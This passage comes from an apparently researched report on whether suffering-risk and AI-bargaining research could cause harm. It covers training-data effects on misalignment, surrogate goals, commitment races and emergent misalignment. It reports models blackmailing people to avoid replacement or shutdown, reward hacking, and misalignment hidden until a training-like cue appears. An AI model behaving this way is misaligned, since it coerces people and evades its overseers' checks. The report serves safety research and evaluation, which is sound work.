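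After post-training, however, the model that had seen misalignment stories throughout its earlier training chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent of the time against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. The same kind of stories did lasting harm when they appeared only near the end of the earlier training, even though there were far fewer of them.

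This makes it hard to predict the effect of a paper on suffering risks. A paper on a public website would probably be one of billions of documents in a model's main training data, which is closer to the condition that reduced misaligned answers. If a company instead trained a model on a collection of AI safety papers at the end of training, that would be closer to the harmful condition.

Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality questionnaire that covered Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the closest they came to testing for cruelty. Alignment stories lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores before post-training, but post-training removed most of the differences between models.

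The experiment only had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting, and the models were too small to carry out complicated tasks. The team trained only one model for each condition, so some differences could be due to chance. They also left out reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at practice problems, although companies now use it heavily.

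### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026 a team at OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions. After its main training, one version trained on 230,000 of the alignment stories, about 340 million tokens. Another trained on the same number of misalignment stories, and the third trained on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The team left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the stories.

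On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and all three chose the aligned option much more often than the earlier models. The differences mostly disappeared in tests that were less like the stories. In conversation tests, the versions trained on alignment and misalignment stories usually scored about the same, and neither did worse than the version trained without stories. The version trained on misalignment stories did best on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tests that involved carrying out tasks, some of which tempted the models to cheat or break rules secretly, average scores did not differ significantly.

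One of the conversation tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The version trained on alignment stories behaved better than the version trained on misalignment stories, but training on misalignment stories did not make blackmail more likely than training on no such stories. This was the closest either experiment came to testing extortion, and the result gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation of its own blackmail results. OpenAI suggests that stories about AI misbehaviour, whether they set a good or bad example, may make the problem more noticeable to a model and so make later training more effective.

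Text about AI may still affect large models. The OpenAI team acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that stories might have more influence earlier in training, and that the models may have behaved well because they recognised the tests.

The point about timing has some support. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on good values into their models' training text. Inserting them from the start changed which values the models put first and how they acted in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but inserting them only at the end changed neither. The advantage of starting early, measured by how often models chose the risky option, grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one with more training. The larger model had only 3 billion parameters, and the team tested good values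 rather than harmful ones. Still, OpenAI added its stories only late in training, so its null result may not apply to text that a model is trained on from the beginning.

Other work suggests that the effects of such text are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about either following a fairness charter or maximising profit. They then fine-tuned the models, training them briefly on examples of a particular task. When the examples fitted both motives, a charter-trained model followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit instead, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

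*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, as compatible with being a good AI. They hoped this would stop a model that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it did not.

If good values learned from documents are this easy to override, harmful ones may be too, which makes papers on suffering risks slightly less worrying. The experiment by Baines and colleagues also shows that a model's answers in conversation can be a poor guide to what it will do. A company that asks a model whether it approves of threats might learn very little about whether it would make them.

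### Threats of suffering and the size of the field

Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI tested threats of extreme suffering. Their stories were about deception, power-seeking and similar failures. Hiding information from developers is a different fault from threatening to torture someone to win a negotiation, and text might influence the two differently.

They also did not test how much influence one small field's writing could have. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the added stories made up about 1 per cent of the text, with thousands of documents for each article question. Suppose, for illustration, that everything ever written about suffering risks comes to 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 75 books. It would make up 0.002 per cent of a training set of 500 billion tokens, one five-hundredth of the stories' share. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would be one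 ten-thousandth of the stories' share.

This is the best reason to think the AI route is a small danger, but it may understate the field's influence. A model's response to a situation depends mostly on text about similar situations. Stories about human blackmailers are common, but much less has been written about one AI system threatening another with the suffering of artificial minds, and researchers on suffering risks may have written a large share of it. The Claude 4 case, if Anthropic's explanation is correct, involved a small set of transcripts that closely matched the situation in which the model misbehaved.

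The form of the writing probably matters too. For rules missing from the later training, Baines and colleagues found that their documents had less effect when they described the rules without showing an AI following them. Most papers on suffering risks discuss threats in general terms and do not show an AI system making one. A published transcript of a model threatening someone would be more worrying than a philosophical essay about threats.

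### What secrecy costs

Researchers could avoid most of these dangers by keeping their work private. The Center on Long-Term Risk already does this with much of its research on strategic readiness. One lasting advantage of secrecy is that researchers can still publish later, whereas they can't take back a paper once it is public.

Fewer people check a proposal that is kept private. Suppose that publishing it adds 1 in 10 million to the chance of a catastrophe by giving someone a harmful idea, while acting on it with an unnoticed flaw would add 1 in a million. Publication then lowers the overall risk if there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that the proposal has such a flaw and that outside readers will find it in time. A chance that high is plausible for a new proposal on AI bargaining, where the Center on Long-Term Risk itself found that many intuitive approaches had unintended consequences.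 It is less plausible for another description of a familiar scenario.

Secrecy also makes it harder for donors to judge an organisation, because outsiders can't tell a group with dangerous findings from one with no findings. Other researchers may waste time repeating unpublished work. OpenAI and Anthropic could follow up the insecure-code experiments by Betley and colleagues because those experiments were public.

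One compromise comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. DiGiovanni similarly plans to send examples of bad reasoning about bargaining to safety teams at AI companies. This method works less well when no fix exists, as with the general fact that compassionate agents are vulnerable to threats.

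The general arguments are already public, so hiding new versions of them would achieve little. There is more reason to restrict detailed advice on making a threat credible and collections of transcripts in which models make threats, because few people need to read them and models are most likely to learn from this kind of text. Researchers could share them privately, or label them so that companies can leave them out of training. Transformer explains that companies can filter out harmful stories about AI or train models on text marked as good or bad, although filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problematic examples.

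Authors can also add a passage in which the AI system refuses to make the threat. Many of the alignment stories that worked so well for Tice and colleagues described an AI system that considered a harmful act and decided against it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* similarly reports that stories about AIs behaving admirably improved the company's models on tests very unlike the stories. OpenAI's results are a reason not to expect much from this, but adding such a passage takes almost no effort.

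### An experiment that would settle the AI question

No laboratory test can show how extortionists or newcomers would respond to the literature, but researchers could test its effect on AI systems. They would train five versions of a model:

- one that reads nothing about suffering risks
- one that reads the existing literature in its natural proportion
- one for which 1 per cent of the text shows AI systems threatening others with extreme suffering
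- one for which 1 per cent shows AI systems refusing to make such threats
- one for which 1 per cent shows AI systems making ordinary threats, such as blackmail

Each version would then go through companies' usual safety and reasoning training. Finally, it would negotiate with other AI systems in a simulated dispute where it could compromise, walk away, make an ordinary threat or threaten to make artificial minds suffer. The researchers would record what it did, because the results from Baines and colleagues show that asking for its opinion is not enough.

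Researchers would need about 2,300 negotiations with each model to distinguish one that makes such threats 1 per cent of the time from one that makes them 2 per cent of the time. They would also need to train each version several times to rule out chance differences between training runs. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so three copies of all five versions would cost about $525,000, more than the Center on Long-Term Risk's entire fundraising request for 2026. The experiment would cost more than that, because models of that size are too weak to negotiate well. An AI company could run it on a larger model much more easily than a charity could.

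The experiment would itself produce a dangerous collection of documents, which the team would have to keep private. A cautious team would first test a milder harm, such as a threat to delete another system's files, and move on to suffering only if that test showed an effect.

If the version trained on the existing literature made such threats no more often than the one trained without it, researchers could publish general work without worrying much about its effect on AI systems. If it made them more often, the field would have good reason to keep even its general arguments out of training data. If the existing literature had no effect but the 1 per cent of text about suffering threats did, the danger would depend on the amount of such text, and the field could keep publishing as long as its writing remained a tiny part of training data.

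## Could research on AI bargaining and threats make conflict worse?

Research on bargaining between AI systems tries to change how those systems negotiate, so it could do harm even if nobody picked up a dangerous idea from a paper. A method that makes disputes less destructive might also make the parties more willing to risk them, and a company might build a half-finished version of it into its products. To judge these dangers, we need to know why parties who would both prefer peace sometimes fight.

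### Why rational parties can still fight

Wars and carried-out threats destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle some deal would leave both better off, but they can miss it by making incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The table gives the payoffs of this "Demand Game", with Aliceland's first.

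| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demands | Bobbesia: army, yields | Bobbesia: no army, demands | Bobbesia: no army, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demands | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yields | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. Each would then like to demand the desert while the other yields, but if both demand it, they fight a devastating war. Nothing in the situation settles who should yield. In one solution that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Sending expert negotiators doesn't remove the danger, because each can decide that the other will back down.

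Private information can also prevent a peaceful deal. Suppose two sides could fight over a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know they are evenly matched, each expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40. But if each has private reasons to think it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Sharing their information may not help, because a weak side has as much reason to claim strength as a strong one.

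People can also bluff about how they expect the bargaining to go. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver gains by claiming to be certain that the other will swerve, whether or not the driver believes it.

Binding promises can prevent some fights and cause others. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each create a successor locked into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If one system did this first and proved it, its rival would have to accept 40 per cent or fight. But proof takes time to check, so each system might lock in its demand before seeing that the other had done the same. Together the successors would demand 120 per cent, and neither could back down. The systems could add a clause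 cancelling the demand if the other side had made an incompatible one. However, a rival that read the clause could demand as much as it liked, so each system might leave the clause out. Researchers call this rush to commit first a commitment race.

### Making conflict less harmful without changing the demands

A safe Pareto improvement keeps the demands the same but makes a clash between them less harmful. In the Demand Game, the two countries could instruct their negotiators to raise no army and choose only between demanding and yielding. If both demand, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the countries also tell the negotiators to treat that outcome as worth −3, perhaps through their pay. The negotiators then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If each demands a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each country's instruction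 has to depend on the other giving the same one, because an armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5.

The pretence that a harmless clash is as bad as a war is important because a negotiator who used the true payoffs would always demand. They would get 1 instead of 0 if the other side demanded, and 2 instead of 1 if it yielded. Always demanding would do no damage between these two countries, but the same habit would be dangerous against a third country that still had an army.

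Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes some of his business decisions, and he tells it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her buying the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead and expect the same response.

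Suppose the agent gives in to 30 per cent of threats of either kind, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. If Alice threatens to buy them, she does so in the 70 per cent of cases in which the agent refuses, which costs Bob an average of $700 per threat. If she threatens to burn the money instead, carrying out the threat costs him nothing. With either threat, Alice gets her way equally often and loses $100 when the agent refuses.

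The two rates have to match closely. If the agent gave in to only 10 per cent of harmless threats, Alice would go back to the advertisements. If it gave in to 50 per cent, she would have reason to make more threats. DiGiovanni suggests giving Alice a very small reason to prefer the harmless threat. For example, the agent might treat a threat to burn $99 as it would a threat to spend $100 on advertisements.

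In another version, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. In the example with a prize of 100, two evenly matched sides would then get 50 each on average instead of 40. DiGiovanni lists single combat as one historical precedent. The loser must be unable to go back on the agreement, so this method needs the same binding commitments that make a commitment race possible.

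A safe Pareto improvement can also leave a conflict unresolved and remove only its worst part. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands a 50 per cent share, while the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With the improvement, they make the same demands and still clash, but each tries to seize control without the device.

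These methods should leave bargaining power unchanged because the new situation has the same structure as the old one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this with a version of Chicken in which both drivers agree to payments that move every payoff halfway towards 5. Each driver's payoff rises from −9 to −2 for a crash, and from 1 to 3 for swerving while the other drives on. Whatever a driver thought best before is still best, so two drivers who disagree about who would swerve can both accept the change. In their computer experiments on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more frequent and larger.

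All of this assumes that an agent will make the same choice in any two situations with the same strategic structure. That is reasonable for an ideal strategist, but a language model might react differently to "I will burn this money" and "I will ruin your restaurant", even if someone has arranged for the two threats to count equally.

### What the main theorem guarantees

A change that would benefit everyone can still fail if each party is afraid to offer it, or if the parties insist on different versions. For example, one side might accept only a lottery based on its chance of winning a real war, while the other insists on even odds. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which each party would choose a compatible method out of self-interest.

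In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other programs before it acts. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting between the people they represent. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. Each assistant may submit a program that always insists on its favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. If both do this, the meeting doesn't happen.

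The proposed programs start with the same demands they would otherwise make. If the demands clash, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. A program can safely make a small offer that is no better for its opponent than giving in completely, because the opponent then gains nothing by holding out for it.

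An outcome is efficient if no party can do better without another doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party expects to do at least as well by using a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Economists call these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, each person's is 1 instead of 0. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this.

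In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explain the assumptions in plainer language. The parties choose their programs independently, and each can see and trust the others' commitments. They know what every outcome is worth to everyone, though Macé and colleagues think the result would be straightforward to extend to private information. No party expects others to bargain harder against it because it has offered a fallback. If these assumptions hold, the two sides in a nuclear standoff will avoid annihilation as long as both would rather accept any demand than be annihilated.

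The theorem guarantees each country only its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Demand Game, an armed country facing an unarmed one gets 5 and the other gets −5, which is efficient because no alternative is as good for the armed country. Either country could be the unarmed one, so the lowest efficient payoff is −5 for each, and war, at −3 each, already satisfies the guarantee. The theorem rules out disasters that are worse for everyone than surrender, but it can still allow very bad wars.

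DiGiovanni also reports that the published algorithm for renegotiating with sets of outcomes offers a fallback unconditionally, so an opponent can renegotiate more aggressively with little to lose. He thinks making the offer conditional should fix this, but wants to check the formal details. A company that had copied the 2024 version into an AI system would have made that system easier to exploit, so a method with a published proof isn't necessarily ready for use.

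### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Parties who expect a clash to be harmless may demand more, just as people with good insurance sometimes take more risks. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that would prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other party had refused to use the method. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other party would refuse.

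An agent can meet one condition and break the other. In his example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't take part. The agent asks for more because it expects a clash to be harmless, then makes the same demand of parties with whom a clash means war.

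An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Agent A must choose how much of a resource to demand before it knows whether its counterpart uses the method. Of its possible counterparts, 70 per cent demand 40 per cent of the resource, 20 per cent demand half, and 10 per cent demand 60 per cent. If the two demands add up to more than the whole resource, A and a counterpart that uses the method settle by simulated conflict, which gives A 50 on average. If the counterpart doesn't use the method, they go to war, which is worth −40 to A.

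A would demand half from parties that don't use the method, because that averages 41, compared with 30 for demanding 60 per cent. It would demand 60 per cent from parties that do, because that averages 57, compared with 50 for demanding half. If A must make the same demand of everyone, 60 per cent is better when more than about 61 per cent of its counterparts use the method. The table shows how often A ends up in a real war.

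| A's policy | Wars if 80% of counterparts use the method | Wars if 65% use it |
|---|---|---|
| No method, demands 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Method, still demands 50% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Method, demand rises to 60% | 6% | 10.5% |

If 80 per cent of counterparts use the method, there are fewer wars than without it even when A becomes greedier, but three times as many as if A had kept its original demand. If only 65 per cent use it, A's higher demand causes more wars than there would be without the method. In both cases, the risk of war with a party that doesn't use the method rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Counterparts that use the method do at least as well as before, but those harmed include parties that never agreed to it and would have reached a deal at 50 per cent.

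Participation independence protects a different group, the parties that accept the method. If A demanded 50 per cent from parties that refused the method and 60 per cent from those that accepted it, accepting could lead to a dispute where refusing would have led to a deal. Careful counterparts would then refuse the method, and nobody would benefit from it.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent also needs foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is less clear, though some of his colleagues consider it important. The numbers above support those colleagues' view, at least while use of the method is far from universal, because early adopters will meet many parties that don't use it.

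An agent may be more cautious if it adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, because it will then care whether the harmless threat is carried out. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing it can add a surrogate goal later, doesn't have this reason for caution. An owner who expects a surrogate goal to take care of threats twenty years from now might likewise take more risks in the meantime, including in how they train the system.

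### Commitments that are too easy to prove, or made too early

Many of these methods require a party to prove what it will do, which could also make its threats more convincing. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. For example, an AI's threat to accept nothing below 80 per cent is much stronger if the other party can read the AI's code than if it suspects a bluff.

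How much the research would be to blame depends on whether it speeds up the development of such tools. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda concerns how AI systems should use commitments, and does not propose building ways to verify them. DiGiovanni wants progress on cooperative uses to outpace progress on aggressive ones. He also worries that companies may make crude commitments too early, which is a reason not to present commitment as a useful new skill for AI systems. An AI system that learned from the literature that moving first is an advantage, but not the precautions, would be more dangerous than one that had read none of it.

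Even a good proposal can fail if each side thinks it can settle its policy first. Suppose a merchant caravan promises to treat bandits carrying toy guns exactly as it would treat bandits carrying real ones. If the caravan expects toy guns, it has less to fear from a fight, so it is tempted to resist more. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns unless the caravan stays as willing to pay as before. If both sides think they can settle their policies first, the caravan resists, the bandits bring real guns, and people get shot, even though both sides knew of an arrangement that would have prevented it.

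Rules written for other reasons, such as the developer's ban on changes to an AI system's values, could have a similar effect. An early company might also commit to one version of simulated conflict that its rivals won't accept. DiGiovanni has considered giving AI systems and their overseers a checklist of such mistakes, but he says it would help little if most of the danger came from a general race to commit, which is "hard to robustly intervene on". In that case, his proposals would do less good than he hopes, but they would not necessarily do harm.

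### Whether cooperative systems are easier to exploit

An AI system that dislikes conflict may attract opponents who take advantage of this. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, considers this danger in the case of spite, which it defines as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. A spiteful agent might reject a poor offer just to hurt the person who made it, so others have reason to offer it more. Removing its spite could therefore leave the agent with worse deals.

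*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* predicts that this effect would be small, because opponents often won't know how spiteful a system is, or will have fixed their own strategy earlier. It also argues that the work matters most if alignment fails, when people would have little reason to mind a misaligned system getting worse deals. Overall, it estimates that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". That is unusually frank for people proposing an intervention, but it is a judgement with no measurement behind it.

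Surrogate goals should avoid this problem, because the agent is no more likely to give in to a threat than before. But threats may become more common even if each one works equally well. Many people who would hesitate to spread false rumours about a restaurant would feel no guilt about burning their own money. If guilt, shame or fear of punishment now prevents many threats, a harmless substitute could lead more people to make them. The restaurant's owner would then lose more through concessions, even though nobody ruined the business.

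Surrogate goals also don't help against a sadist, who would have no reason to accept burning money as a substitute for causing harm.

### What experiments on language models have found

Researchers can already put language models into simple conflicts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a repeated game in which each agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. In one condition, 65 per cent of games ended in conflict. When the game had a fixed end, all of them did. Standard theory predicts this, because an agent that expects an attack in the last round has reason to attack in the round before.

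In their private reasoning, some agents argued for striking first as a precaution, while others tried to sustain cooperation. These models could start a war without being malicious. Communication made mutual first strikes less common, and the wars that remained were mostly attacks by one side. The game had no way to make a clash harmless, so it doesn't test whether safe Pareto improvements would help.

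*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models which started out cooperative became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning in games with other agents, and could then exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers adapted a training method that accounts for how opponents learn, aiming to make models both cooperative and hard to exploit. These findings support the worry that a merely agreeable system would be easy to exploit, and suggest that developers should train for both qualities together.

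Training on zero-sum games might make models spiteful, which would be worse than making them opportunistic. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so a model gets the same reward for helping itself as for hurting its opponent, and it could learn to want the harm. AI developers have a reason to use them: *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) improved language models' reasoning by having the models play zero-sum games against themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether reinforcement learning on such games makes models spiteful in other situations, but it has not published the results. A finding of no effect would be safe to publish and would remove one reason for concern, but a method for making models spiteful might need the same caution as other hazardous findings.

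Measuring spite is difficult because punishment can have a good purpose. In a test from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model and its partner start with 100 points each. The model gives away 50, which the partner receives doubled, and the partner gives nothing. The model now has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. A model that does so may be spiteful, or it may be enforcing a norm that benefits everyone. A cleaner test of spite would give the model the same choice with a partner who had done nothing wrong, in a final round that nobody else would hear about.

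In companies' tests, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. These threats differ from those that AI systems might make while bargaining with each other.

### The first test of surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in what they believe is the first experiment on them, partly funded by the Center on Long-Term Risk. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the matching harmless version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money to bake pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore.

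The team tried four methods. The first was a prompt explaining surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, for which they used 69 scenarios and kept 32 for testing. The third had three steps, done in separate conversations. The model decided whether a threat was harmless, translated it into the equivalent harmful one, and then answered the translation without knowing about the original. The fourth added fine-tuning to the translation step.

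The modified model succeeded if it gave in to the harmless threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the harmful one. The researchers estimated these rates by sampling 20 answers per scenario. They also measured side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because an agent shouldn't become more concerned about burning money in those cases.

| Method | Match between responses to harmless and harmful threats | Typical change in behaviour when there was no threat |
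|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering at once | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close to the best | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also barely changed scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, while the simple prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores. This is good evidence that a company could add a narrow bargaining rule without changing a model much. It also shows that the obvious shortcut, telling the model about surrogate goals, is the least reliable method.

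The preliminary tests should worry anyone planning to use these methods soon. Some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The team had to change the prompts to get varied and sensible responses before it could test anything. A system that gives in to pointless threats, such as by paying to stop someone baking a pizza, is already easy to exploit, and a surrogate goal wouldn't fix that.

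The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business owner could call the police or run his own advertisements, and no one was making decisions for the threatener. The results show that a target can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this, switch to the harmless threat, or make no more threats than before. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with each kind of threat, which would test part of this.

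### The evaluations planned for 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for plain errors in bargaining, including hasty commitments and wrong answers. DiGiovanni also wants to catch models that recommend irreversible demands because a user asked for them, or that overlook a safe Pareto improvement when it is clearly advisable. Other tests would check whether a model is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute, and whether it looks for relevant information before a high-stakes commitment when it has the time and tools.

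He would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the workflow in more detail and explains which failures count as unambiguous. DiGiovanni keeps the working files private and invites collaborators to ask for access.

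He concentrated on narrow mistakes because of the risk of large off-target effects, which he notes in the plan. His expectations suggest that the evaluations would be fairly safe but might achieve little. He thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If so, fixing them would affect few negotiations, although those few might include the ones that matter most.

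He also plans a test of how well AI systems can do research on safe Pareto improvements, and he takes seriously the danger of improving their general reasoning. By default, the charity would use the test internally and not offer it to companies as a training target. This precaution is sensible because training a model on a test of strategic argument could also reward it for finding better ways to coerce people.

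These evaluations would catch bad advice but miss the backfire in the worked example, where the agent understands safe Pareto improvements perfectly and demands more because of them. A model could pass every comprehension test and still violate foreknowledge independence. The charity would need to add a test that compares what a model demands from an opponent that will not use the method, before and after the model learns that the method is available.

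### Findings that would show help or harm

Researchers could run that comparison with current models. One group of AI agents would negotiate without any special method, a second would have a surrogate goal or simulated conflict built in, and a third would only read about these methods. All three would face some opponents that used the method and some that did not, and the opponents would choose whether to make threats and which ones.

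The research would look helpful if threateners switched to harmless threats and carried out fewer damaging ones, without threatening more often or winning more concessions. Demands on opponents outside the scheme would also have to stay the same. The results would look harmful if agents with the method demanded more from everyone, if threats became much more common, or if opponents offered worse deals to any agent known to have a fallback. If agents that only read about the methods rushed to commit to demands, that would be a reason to keep such material out of prompts and training data until researchers had fixed the problem.

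A small experiment could detect a large effect. Researchers would need about 60 negotiations in each group to distinguish a 10 per cent rate of conflict from a 30 per cent rate, as in the example. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800 in each group, which is still feasible with software agents in a short game. Stronger models might behave differently, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as models improved, ideally with agents that had gone through the kind of competitive training that makes models opportunistic.

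Outside the laboratory, the most informative evidence would be how companies used the charity's examples. It would be encouraging if a company corrected a specific error and found in its own tests that its models bargained as hard as before. It would be a bad sign if a company advertised its AI agents as immune to threats or publicly promised that they would never back down, particularly if it cited this research as the reason it could safely do so.

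## Could the work speed up AI or leave it partly aligned?

Companies have a commercial reason to adopt safety research, because a model that behaves badly is hard to sell. A finding that makes models behave better could bring more powerful ones into use sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. DiGiovanni warned that such a finding could also make a company complacent, so that it stops looking for a problem that is only partly solved.

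Partly aligning AI could also be dangerous, because a system with a distorted version of human concerns might cause more suffering than one that doesn't care about minds at all. Writers on suffering risks call this a near miss.

Research on personas is a good test of both worries. A persona is the character a language model adopts in its answers, such as the polite assistant most users know. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies malicious personas because it considers them an alignment failure that matters especially for suffering risks. AI companies have already used its findings.

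### How narrow training makes a model malicious

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) returns to the insecure-code experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They named this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the model to do any of those things.

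Two comparisons suggest why training a model on insecure code can make it hostile in unrelated contexts. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so, apparently, did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. So the flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is hostile, and training may have made that character more likely in other contexts too. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model built for programming.

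A model could in principle learn to write bad code and change in no other way. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that general misalignment fits the training examples better than narrow misalignment does, and holds up better when the model is disturbed. The researchers could get a model to learn the narrow kind only by adding a term to the training objective.

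### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, found a simple way to limit this spread. Before training, they add to each example an instruction asking for the trait they don't want, and they leave the instruction out when they test the model.

In their simplest demonstration, a model trained to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters also used both for unrelated requests. When the team put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, the trained model answered in English but still often wrote in capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

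Researchers nearly eliminated emergent misalignment by using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. This worked for models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating to get a high score, and on Woodruff's statements of unpopular taste. The models still learned the narrow task, so those trained on insecure code went on writing it. The method needs no extra data and no change to the training objective. The researchers tested it only on training in which a model imitates examples, and left open whether it would work with reinforcement learning.

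Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. To reduce it, researchers at OpenAI proposed mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones or training on harmless examples afterwards.

### What the fixes leave behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested all three approaches and found that each could hide misalignment without removing it. The models did well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained a cue that resembled their training data. For models trained on insecure code, asking for the answer as a string in the Python programming language was enough to cause this.

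| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python format | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python format | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Python format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
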